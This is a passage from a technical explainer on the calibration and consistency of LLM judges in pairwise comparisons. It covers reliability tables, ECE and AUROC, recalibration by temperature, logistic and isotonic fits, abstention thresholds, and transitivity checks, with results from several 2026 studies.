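"Calibration" is also used loosely to mean accuracy, although a judge can be accurate without being calibrated. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), for example, reports under "judge calibration" that GPT-5.5 picked the right answer in half of 20 mathematical pairs.

### The reliability table

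A reliability table groups verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is one for an imaginary judge's verdicts on 1,000 pairs.

| Average confidence in the winner | Pairs | Correct verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 65% | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 50% | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each group:

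$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert.$$

Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting ties as half. This judge has an AUROC of 0.61 because its 680 correct verdicts are only somewhat more concentrated in the top group than its 320 wrong ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a judge can be far too confident everywhere and still have a high AUROC.

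Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The judge in the table is right 68 per cent of the time. If we keep its verdicts but replace every confidence with 0.68, the ECE falls to zero and the AUROC to 0.5. The new scores are perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which verdicts to check. A judge that reports c(A,B) = 0.5 for every pair is also calibrated, provided that the answers are labelled A and B at random.

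The Brier score rewards both properties. It is 0.223 for the original judge, 0.218 for the one that always reports 0.68, and 0.208 for one that reports 0.75, 0.65 and 0.50 for the three groups. So the original confidences scored worse than a constant 0.68, even though they contained useful information.

ECE also depends on how the verdicts are grouped. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a group, so wide groups can hide errors. Narrow groups can exaggerate them, because chance alone produces gaps when a group has few verdicts. With 50 verdicts in a group and a true accuracy of 70 per cent, even a perfectly calibrated judge has an average gap of about 0.05. *Calibrating LLM Judges* therefore relies mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which needs no groups. It sorts the verdicts by confidence, keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, and measures the difference between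 the total's highest and lowest values. The paper gives more weight to verdicts with high confidence, because a developer is likely to accept those without checking.

### Stated numbers against token probabilities

Landesberg compared a judge's stated probability with its token probability for the answer "A" on 490 pairs. The judge in Landesberg's pairwise tests was GPT-5, but the description of this experiment doesn't name the model that supplied the token probabilities.

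| Range of reports | Average stated probability | A won | Average token probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

A won only 61 per cent of the time when the token probability averaged 0.98, and 76 per cent of the time when the stated probability averaged 0.88. Over the five ranges, the mean gap between probability and win rate was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated probabilities.

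These means give every range the same weight, so they are not ECEs. Most token probabilities fell in the two outer ranges, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so their ECE would probably be above 0.3. The sample is also small. Even if each range held 98 pairs, a win rate near 50 per cent would have a standard error of five percentage points, so the drop from 53 to 46 per cent among the stated probabilities could easily be due to chance. The gap at 0.98 is much too large to be due to chance, provided that the range holds a reasonable share of the pairs.

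In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) measured ECE and AUROC for four open-weight judges on 2,000 pairs without ties from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. Their results for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench follow.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Token probability, one order | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Whether the verdicts in the two orders agree | 0.204 | 0.679 |
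| Token probability averaged over both orders | 0.174 | 0.777 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst AUROC. Its AUROC of 0.450 means that wrong verdicts tended to carry slightly higher confidence than correct ones. This judge was right on 75 per cent of the pairs, so it could have got the same ECE by stating a confidence near 0.87 for every pair. Across all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, AUROC was between 0.450 and 0.502 for stated confidence and between 0.685 and 0.822 for the order-averaged probability.

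Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to compare answers, is an extreme case. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 on all three benchmarks, and its ECE was the difference between its accuracy and 0.5 (for example, 0.271 for an accuracy of 77.1 per cent). A confidence of 0.5 on every pair would produce these results. Perhaps the model wrote no usable number and the software filled in 0.5 by default.

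### Why the two studies disagree

Landesberg recommends stated probabilities over token probabilities, whereas a reader of Badshah and colleagues would avoid stated probabilities. The measurements conflict less than the advice, because stated confidence had a lower ECE than single-order token probability in 10 of the 12 combinations in Badshah and colleagues' study, which agrees with Landesberg. But Landesberg did not report AUROC or test averaging over both orders.

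The two scores also had different definitions. Landesberg asked for the probability that A was better, so an undecided judge should answer 0.5. Badshah and colleagues asked for a verdict plus a score from 0 (a total guess) to 1 (absolute certainty). A guess between two answers is right half the time, so a judge that correctly answers 0 when it guesses looks badly underconfident if its score is read as the probability that it is right. Comparing such a score s with accuracy would first require converting it to something like 0.5 + s/2.

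That conversion would change the ECE but not the AUROC, because it keeps the scores in the same order. So the scale can't explain why the stated scores failed to separate good verdicts from bad. A more likely reason is the judges themselves. Badshah and colleagues used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the AUROC of stated confidence on JudgeBench for judges that reasoned first was 0.47 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.58 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.69 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Stated confidence is evidently informative for only some judges, and a developer needs labelled pairs to find out whether it is for theirs.

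### How widespread overconfidence is

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, which match a correct answer with a subtly wrong one. They obtained confidence by asking the judges for it, by sampling ten verdicts, and from token probabilities where available. The ECEs of four judges show the range.

| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | Stated | Ten samples | Token probability |
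|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probabilities for six of the eight judges that had both. Measuring confidence by the agreement among several sampled verdicts did not reliably lower ECE. With ten samples, Claude Sonnet 4's ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.35, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.30 to 0.14. If a judge makes the same mistake in all ten samples, this method gives the wrong verdict a confidence of 1.

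The weakest judges, Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4.1-nano, were right on only 20 and 27 per cent of pairs, although guessing between two answers should give 50 per cent. JudgeBench counts a verdict as wrong if it changes when the answers are swapped. If Tian and colleagues followed this rule, some of the measured overconfidence is order bias, because a judge's reported confidence covers its verdict in one order and does not predict whether it would repeat that verdict in the other.

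Some evidence on the calibration of models at the frontier in the first half of 2026 comes from other tasks. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the ECE was 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester did better than all of them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs. The average calibration error was 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini, so a developer could trust GPT-5.2's most confident claims much more than Gemini's.

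Token probabilities still look poorly calibrated. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), where models judged research, token probabilities had a mean ECE of 0.701 for GPT-5.2 and 0.626 for GPT-5.5 (with reasoning switched off). None of these three studies measured confidence in pairwise comparisons, and confidence that reliably indicates whether a model's own proof is right may not indicate whether its preference between two essays matches a reader's.

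### Rescaling the numbers

A developer with labelled pairs can repair calibration without changing the judge. The simplest repair divides the log-odds of each report by a constant T, called a temperature:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function. A T above 1 pulls every report towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes it away. The developer usually picks the T with the lowest log loss on the labelled pairs. The arithmetic is the same as for a sampling temperature, but the developer applies it after the judge has answered.

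No single temperature can calibrate Landesberg's token probabilities. A report of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89, and the observed 61 per cent has log-odds of 0.45, so T would have to be 3.89/0.45 ≈ 8.7. A report of 0.03 has log-odds of −3.48, and the observed 31 per cent has log-odds of −0.80, so T would have to be about 4.3. The middle ranges are worse, because A won only 36 per cent of the pairs at 0.69, and no positive temperature can move a report across 0.5.

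A compromise of T = 6 turns 0.98 into 0.66 and 0.03 into 0.36. Both are about five points too high, which suggests adding a constant that lowers every report. Logistic regression does this by fitting two numbers, a and b:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(a + b\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right).$$

With a = −0.21 and b = 0.17, the formula gives 0.61 and 0.31, matching both observed rates. However, the constant a breaks complementarity. If a coherent judge reports c(A,B) = 0.98 and c(B,A) = 0.02, the repaired values are 0.61 and 0.29, which add up to about 0.9 instead of 1. The constant is negative because answers called A tend to do worse than their scores suggest, and it lowers the score of whichever answer is called A.

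A constant like this can have two causes. The judge may favour the answer shown first, in which case lowering that answer's score corrects a real bias. Or the stronger answers in the sample may happen to have been labelled B more often, in which case the correction will be wrong on new pairs. Randomizing the order keeps this imbalance small, so a developer who can run each pair in only one order can keep the constant as an estimate of order bias.

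If the developer has already averaged the scores over both orders, the constant should be zero. The developer can ensure this by entering every pair in the fit twice, once with log-odds z and outcome y and once with −z and 1 − y. Fitted separately, the two copies would give constants of equal size and opposite sign, so the combined fit gives a constant of zero. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, gets the same symmetry by leaving the constant out, and proves that the estimated win rates of two systems then add up to 1.

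The same method can convert separate scores into a probability of preference. Sood fitted it to the difference between two scores from GPT-4.1-nano, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a slope of 4.26. An answer that scores 0.1 higher than another therefore has a 60 per cent chance of being better. The low figure is understandable, since 61 per cent of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. Most pairs in the fit combined answers to different prompts, so the slope may not suit two answers to the same prompt.

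Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions. It fits the best step function that never decreases, merging neighbouring groups whenever their win rates are in the wrong order. Landesberg's five groups of token probabilities, from lowest to highest, had win rates of 31, 57, 38, 36 and 61 per cent. The middle three are out of order, so the method pools them and, if the groups are equally large, reports 0.44 for each. Fitting to both orders of every pair restores complementarity, giving 0.35 for the lowest group, 0.5 for the middle three and 0.65 for the highest. A report near 1 then means a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a report in the middle three groups means an even chance.

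Because isotonic regression is so flexible, its steps follow chance variation in the sample when there are few labelled pairs, and it can erase real differences between scores by pooling them into one value. A one-parameter fit is safer with a few hundred pairs, while isotonic regression becomes more attractive with thousands. In either case, the developer should measure ECE after recalibration on pairs not used in the fit.

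### What rescaling cannot repair

Dividing log-odds by a temperature doesn't change which answer a judge prefers or how its verdicts rank by confidence, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same. Landesberg proves that when a judge chooses among several answers, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores likewise keeps the same answer on top. In a test with five judges, such transformations improved the correlation between the judges' scores and the reference by 23 per cent on average, but hardly changed the benefit of letting the judge choose among answers.

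The probes in *Calibrating LLM Judges* mainly improved calibration, although they use information that the reported number lacks and so could also improve discrimination. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, a probe reduced the ECE on JudgeBench from 0.145 for stated confidence to 0.077, but the AUROC only rose from 0.580 to 0.581. For the Qwen judge, the ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.059 and the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71.

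The same probes made calibration worse on RewardBench, where the Llama judge's ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.067 and the Qwen judge's from 0.027 to 0.106. RewardBench is easier, so judges that always report high confidence are usually right there, but the probes had learned from other data to give cautious scores. The researchers point out that caution may be useful when a wrong verdict has serious consequences. It is still a calibration error, and a developer who sends low-confidence pairs to experts will have them review some pairs unnecessarily.

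The other way to improve calibration is to make the verdicts more accurate. Tian and colleagues gave one model the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several judges and had it make the final decision. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy on JudgeBench was 86 per cent and ECE was 0.064, compared with 80 per cent and 0.108 for a majority vote of the judges. The results depended heavily on the model used. GPT-4o was right on only 50 per cent of pairs in the same role, no better than on its own.

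### Accepting some verdicts and rejecting others

A calibrated judge makes it easy to decide which verdicts to accept. If a developer can tolerate errors in 10 per cent of accepted verdicts, accepting only those with a confidence of at least 0.9 should be safe. This rule is unsafe with an uncalibrated judge. When Badshah and colleagues applied it to single-order token probabilities on MT-Bench, 18 to 25 per cent of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

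Their alternative doesn't require the confidences to be calibrated, only that higher confidence usually means fewer errors. It has four steps:

1. Run the judge in both orders on a set of labelled pairs and average the two probabilities for each pair.
2. Rank the pairs by how far the average is from 0.5.
3. Find the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted pairs satisfy the inequality below, where α is the tolerated error rate.
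4. Accept new verdicts that pass the threshold and abstain on the rest.

$$\text{errors} \le \alpha \times \text{accepted} - 1.$$

With α = 0.1, a threshold that accepts 200 labelled pairs may let through at most 19 errors. This is one fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs, to leave a margin for the next, unseen pair. A threshold that accepts fewer than ten pairs can never qualify, and if no threshold qualifies, the judge abstains on every pair.

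Badshah and colleagues state that this procedure guarantees that the expected number of wrong accepted verdicts is at most α times the expected number accepted, averaged over possible calibration sets and new pairs. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new pair with any labelled pair would not change the probability of the whole set. Random draws from the same pool satisfy this assumption, but it probably fails when the calibration set comes from last year's models and the new pairs come from this year's.

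As stated, the guarantee is too strong even when exchangeability holds. A judge that tosses a coin is a counterexample, with ten labelled pairs and α = 0.1. On average, all ten verdicts are right in one of every 1,024 calibration sets, and the procedure then accepts every new verdict. Otherwise it accepts none. So half of the verdicts it accepts are wrong, instead of at most a tenth. The proof treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs even after the threshold has been chosen to fit the calibration pairs, which makes the procedure accept more verdicts when the judge did well on those pairs by chance.

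This matters little when a judge is informative and labels are plentiful. In 1,000 random splits of each benchmark, with half the pairs used for calibration, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent. The share of verdicts accepted at the 10 per cent limit varied widely.

| Judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 43% | 59% |
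| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 47% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 55% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 58% | 94% |

The high shares of accepted verdicts on RewardBench are partly due to the benchmark being easy. Without any abstention, the 32-billion-parameter judge was wrong on only 12 per cent of those pairs. On JudgeBench, the two smaller judges could accept only 2 and 11 per cent of their verdicts. Stricter limits also reduce the share accepted. At a limit of 5 per cent, even the Llama judge accepted only 7 per cent of its verdicts on MT-Bench.

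The number of labels is a smaller obstacle. The Llama judge accepted 50 per cent of its MT-Bench verdicts with 200 labelled pairs and 55 per cent with 1,000. Errors in the labels matter much more. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the calibration labels at random, the share of verdicts the same judge accepted fell to 2 per cent. Even a perfect judge would appear wrong on a tenth of such pairs, which uses up the entire error allowance.

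Accepting only the most confident verdicts controls how many errors get through, but not how serious they are. Landesberg separates the chance that the judge has chosen the wrong answer from how much worse that answer is. Expert review is most useful where the product of the two is large. In a test on 500 prompts, the judge chose among four answers to each prompt, and an expert could check a quarter of the choices. Picking prompts by the gap between the judge's top two scores achieved 5 per cent of the possible benefit over random selection, while picking those with the widest intervals around the judge's scores achieved 26 per cent. The intervals helped to select prompts even though they were miscalibrated, with nominal 95 per cent intervals containing the reference score only 74 per cent of the time.

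### Calibrated to whom

A judge can only be calibrated to a particular kind of label. If it has learned to predict the choice of one random annotator, it will look underconfident against majority votes, which favour the popular answer more often than a single annotator does. It could look overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated against verified answers, because the popular answer may be wrong. Each test is valid, but a repair fitted to one kind of label will not work for another.

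Individual annotators' choices are the natural reference for predicting what the next user will choose. Majority labels suit a developer who wants one policy for everyone, although they depend on the size of the panel. Verified answers are best for proofs and code, where people can agree on the wrong answer, but most writing has no answer that can be verified.

The reference labels may also come from another model. Sood notes that GPT-5 produced the reference labels in a public sample of chatbot answers, which were generated by the same kinds of system that Landesberg compares. Landesberg takes the reference scores as given. If GPT-5 supplied those too, the 61 and 76 per cent in the 490-pair experiment measure the judge's agreement with GPT-5, and people might agree with the judge more or less often.

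Changing the population changes the win rates even if the answers stay the same. Suppose a judge reports 0.7 for a set of pairs, half about code and half about poetry, and A wins 90 per cent of the code pairs and 50 per cent of the poetry pairs. The judge is calibrated on the whole set but wrong by 20 percentage points on each half. If users start asking mostly about code, the judge becomes underconfident overall. Sood suggests letting the repair depend on features such as topic or answer length, which helps if the developer has enough labels for each combination.

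Changing the systems under comparison has a similar effect. Ignoring ties, Landesberg's judge ranked pairs of answers correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when one answer was deliberately unhelpful, but only 67.6 per cent of the time when the answers came from similar systems. A repair fitted on the first kind of pair would greatly overstate the judge's reliability on the second. As a developer's models improve, their answers are likely to become closer in quality, so a repair that was accurate for old versions may overstate the judge's reliability on new ones.

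Badshah and colleagues measured this kind of failure directly. When they set the threshold on RewardBench and used it on the harder MT-Bench, 16 to 19 per cent of the accepted verdicts were wrong, rather than the intended 10 per cent. When they set it on MT-Bench and used it on RewardBench, the error rate was only 3.5 to 5.3 per cent, so the judge abstained more than it needed to. Thresholds transferred much better between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, with error rates between 7.9 and 12.2 per cent. The obvious remedy is to collect a few hundred labels from the new source, because a judge's average confidence can stay the same while its accuracy falls.

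### From pairs to rankings

Reward models also produce probabilities that can be tested in this way. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, gives the probability that answer i is the best of several as

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where the s are the reward model's scores. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, applied this to RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four candidate answers. Reward models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate, but the match was imperfect. It was closest for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that in mathematics a small slip can make an answer completely wrong, so the size of a score difference is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

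Part of a reward model's ECE comes only from the scale of its scores. Doubling all the scores doesn't change which answer in each pair scores higher, but it makes the probabilities more extreme. A developer can correct this by dividing the scores by a temperature, so a high ECE is a weak reason to reject a reward model that ranks answers well.

A model can give correct probabilities for every pair and still give wrong probabilities for rankings. Suppose all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely, but a model gives probability 1/3 to each of ABC and CBA, and 1/12 to each of the other four. All its pairwise probabilities are 0.5, which is correct. But it gives B a 1 in 6 chance of coming first, when the true chance is 1 in 3. Thies and colleagues found a related problem in real data on films and politics. A method that learned each pair separately was the best calibrated on pairs, but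 became poorly calibrated when they converted its output into a Plackett–Luce model. A developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers should therefore check how often the chosen answer is the best, even if the judge has a good ECE on pairs.

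## Consistency across orders and across triples

In the running example, a judge reports c(A,B) = 0.7, c(B,C) = 0.7 and c(A,C) = 0.6. These scores look inconsistent, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, A's lead over C should be the largest of the three. Checking for this kind of inconsistency requires no reference labels, so it is an easy way to test a judge, although it is less clear what a failure means.

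### Swapping the two answers

The simplest check needs only one pair. Complementarity requires

$$c(A,B) + c(B,A) = 1,$$

where the judge sees A first for the first score and B first for the second. If it reports 0.7 and 0.5, the sum is 1.2, so it favours whichever answer comes first. A sum below 1 means that it favours the second. Averaging over both orders makes the final scores complementary whatever the judge does, so a developer has to run this check on the raw scores.

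Most studies instead count flips, which are pairs where the judge changes its verdict after the swap. The two measures can give different results. If a judge scores the first answer 0.95 when A comes first and 0.45 when B does, the scores add up to 1.4, but A wins both times. Scores of 0.52 in both orders add up to only 1.04, yet the verdict flips. If a judge always adds a constant β to the log-odds of the first answer, its verdict flips only on close pairs, where its unbiased log-odds are between −β and β.

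### Three answers at a time

Transitivity requires a judge who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. For graded scores there are several versions of this requirement. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines three, all of which apply when c(A,B) and c(B,C) are at least 0.5:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires c(A,C) to be at least 0.5.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires c(A,C) to be at least the smaller of the other two scores.
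- Strong stochastic transitivity requires c(A,C) to be at least the larger of the two.

Two further rules predict an exact value. Tanino's additive rule, which *Group decision making with q-rung orthopair hesitant fuzzy preference relations* (2022) restates, adds up the distances from 0.5. For complementary scores, this gives

$$c(A,C) = c(A,B) + c(B,C) - 0.5.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A is preferred to C equal the log-odds for A over B plus the log-odds for B over C. If both of those scores are 0.7, each has log-odds of 0.85, and their sum converts back to a probability of 0.845 for A over C.

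| Condition | Required c(A,C) after 0.7 and 0.7 | Reported 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.5 | passes |
| Moderate | at least 0.7 | fails |
| Strong | at least 0.7 | fails |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.845 | fails |
| Additive | 0.9 | fails |

The moderate and strong conditions coincide here only because the first two scores are equal. If those scores were 0.6 and 0.9, the moderate condition would require c(A,C) to be at least 0.6, and the strong condition would require at least 0.9. Bradley–Terry would predict 0.93, and the additive rule would predict 1. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter moderate condition, under which c(A,C) must exceed the smaller of the first two scores unless all three scores are equal.

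A failure can also be due to chance. If each score in the example is a share of ten runs, the gap between the reported 0.6 and the predicted 0.845 is only about 1.1 standard errors in log-odds. With a hundred runs per pair, the same gap would be 3.5 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

### How much consistency to demand

Strong transitivity rules out some sensible judgments. Suppose B is a copy of A with one typo, and C is an unrelated answer that is slightly worse than both. A judge might report c(A,B) = 0.99 and c(B,C) = 0.6. Strong transitivity then requires c(A,C) to be at least 0.99, even though fixing one typo should barely raise the judge's confidence above 0.6.

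He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that allows for this. Confidence depends on the gap in quality divided by a distance between the two options, so a small gap can be decisive when the options are nearly identical. The model always satisfies moderate transitivity:

1. The distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.
2. The gap in quality between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps.
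3. So the ratio of gap to distance for A and C is at least the sum of the gaps divided by the sum of the distances.
4. That figure lies between the ratios for the two shorter steps, so c(A,C) can't be below the smaller of the two scores.

Moderate transitivity is also the model's only testable implication, as He and Natenzon prove. Similarly, a maximally rational chooser, as defined in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), may violate strong transitivity but not a slightly weakened form of moderate transitivity. The running example violates even moderate transitivity, so different distances between the answers can't explain it.

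Differences between people can produce these scores. Suppose 40 per cent of a population ranks the answers A, B, C, 20 per cent ranks them B, C, A, 20 per cent C, A, B, 10 per cent A, C, B and 10 per cent B, A, C. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet 70 per cent prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C and only 60 per cent prefer A to C. If a score means the share of people who prefer one answer to the other, all three scores could therefore be correct. They could also describe a judge who is unsure which of these rankings an expert holds.

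If a judge's confidences come from a mixture of rankings, the only lower limit on c(A,C) is c(A,B) + c(B,C) − 1, which is 0.4 when both confidences are 0.7. A ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, and the judge gives each of those a probability of 0.3. A coherent judge could therefore have c(A,C) below 0.5, which violates even weak transitivity. The stricter conditions don't follow from the laws of probability alone, because they also assume a single scale of quality.

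Analysts still have a practical reason to assume strong transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, under strong transitivity, the preference probabilities among n items can be estimated with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Under only the moderate or weak condition, the worst-case error stays above a fixed constant no matter how many items there are.

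### Ties need not be transitive

If a judge notices only quality gaps above a threshold, its ties need not be transitive. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the qualities of A, B and C are 1.4, 0.7 and 0. Then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Many checks also require ties to be transitive, so they would wrongly count these judgments as inconsistent.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, worked out a theory of preferences in which indifference need not be transitive and the smallest noticeable difference may vary along the scale. In Luce's example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. A series of 401 cups runs from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't tell any cup from the next, but can easily tell the first from the last.

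A threshold explains only some inconsistencies. If A beats B and B beats C, both gaps exceed the threshold, so the gap between A and C must exceed it too. A tie between A and C would then be a contradiction, as would a win for C.

### TrustJudge and the role of ties

*TrustJudge* measures two kinds of inconsistency. A score–comparison conflict occurs when separate scores and a direct comparison disagree about a pair. This includes pairs in which the answer with the higher score only ties, and pairs with equal scores in which the comparison names a winner. A set of answers is non-transitive if it contains three answers such that

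- A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C, or
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C.

Luce's coffee drinker would fail the second test.

The researchers tested several judges on answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a collection of difficult user queries. Their ordinary procedure presents each pair of answers in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. Their alternative adds up each outcome's probabilities over the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total.

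| Judge | Score–comparison conflicts | Non-transitive sets of five answers | Exact match with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% → 14.89% | 15.22% → 4.40% | 80.42% → 81.61% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% → 22.60% | 24.33% → 6.01% | 78.67% → 81.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% → 23.75% | 37.03% → 8.46% | 75.67% → 81.68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% → 29.15% | 54.69% → 17.76% | 72.06% → 78.91% |

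The rates in the third column are higher than the share of triples with violations, because a set of five answers contains ten triples and is counted if any one of them has a violation. If violations were independent, the 15.22 per cent rate would correspond to about 1.6 per cent of triples. For sets of four, the same judge's rate fell from 7.23 to 1.94 per cent.

*TrustJudge* reduced score–comparison conflicts by replacing whole-number scores from 1 to 5 with the mean of the judge's score distribution on a 100-point scale. Two means are rarely equal, so the judge almost never gives two responses the same score and then prefers one of them. G-Eval, an earlier method that also uses score probabilities, achieves much of the same reduction. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, its conflict rate was 15.77 per cent, compared with 14.89 per cent for *TrustJudge*.

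Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, report that 85 to 90 per cent of the transitivity violations in *TrustJudge*'s data involved ties. The new procedure produces fewer ties, which would reduce violations even if it chose the winners badly. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. If we break both ties by tossing a coin, the result is a cycle only when B beats A and C beats B, so three-quarters of these violations disappear. Coin tosses would also turn a quarter of three-way ties into new cycles. The falls in the table are between 68 and 77 per cent, roughly what coin tosses would achieve if three-way ties were rare.

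Breaking ties by coin toss could also have raised exact match, because a tie earns nothing when the reference names a winner, and a coin would be right half the time. The 70-billion-parameter judge gained only 1.2 points. The 16-point gain that Wang, Zhang and Choi got from averaging before the verdict is better evidence, because they gave ties half credit, so coin tosses would have gained nothing on average. The summed probabilities therefore contain information, at least for a small judge, but the fall in non-transitivity is a poor measure of how much.

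### Testing judges without labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, from December 2025, uses consistency to evaluate judges without human labels. The researchers collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had thirteen judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders. The six answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini-2.5-Flash in the hard version.

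The first measure is the share of pairs on which the verdicts from the two orders disagree. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy | Changes needed, easy | Inconsistent pairs, hard | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 1.09 | 25.0% | 4.08 |
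| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 2.50 | 50.2% | 7.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 57.3% | 8.87 |

The second measure adds little to the first. Each inconsistent pair requires at least one change, so the number of changes is at least 15 times the share of inconsistent pairs. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the easy version, that minimum is 1.08, and the measured value is 1.09. Across the table, order inconsistency alone accounts for 92 to 99 per cent of the changes. The second measure also requires ties to be transitive, so it would penalize a judge that declares a tie whenever the difference between two items falls below a threshold.

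The researchers also tested people and found 14.5 per cent of pairs inconsistent on the easy version and 33.2 per cent on the hard one. They conclude that human judgment is an unreliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that no one would remember their earlier choice. The figures therefore include ordinary disagreement between people and don't measure how often one person would contradict themselves.

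### Whether an inconsistent judge is a poor judge

The case for choosing judges by their consistency runs as follows:

1. The correct order of a set of answers contains no cycles and doesn't depend on which answer the judge sees first.
2. So when two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong.
3. The number of contradictions therefore sets a minimum on the number of errors.
4. A judge that makes more errors produces a worse ranking.
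5. So the less consistent of two judges is the worse one.

The label-free study makes the argument up to the third step and gives evidence for the link with errors. Across its thirteen judges, the two consistency measures correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks with known answers.

This minimum can be far below the actual error rate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, but could still be wrong about half the time. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias. They also separate consistency within a run from stability across runs. A judge that invents a random ranking for each run and answers every comparison accordingly is perfectly consistent within each run, but its rankings are worthless. Another judge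 might contradict itself in the same way every run and so always produce the same ranking.

For consistency within a run, they use a coefficient that the statisticians Kendall and Smith devised. If T is the number of cycles of three among n items, and T_max the largest number possible, then

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

With five items, T_max is 5, so a single cycle gives ζ = 0.8. If a judge tosses a coin for every pair, a quarter of all triples form cycles on average, which puts ζ near 0 when n is large. The running example fails moderate transitivity, but its ζ is 1 because it has no cycles once we reduce its scores to winners.

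Pokharel and colleagues had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama was always the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs.

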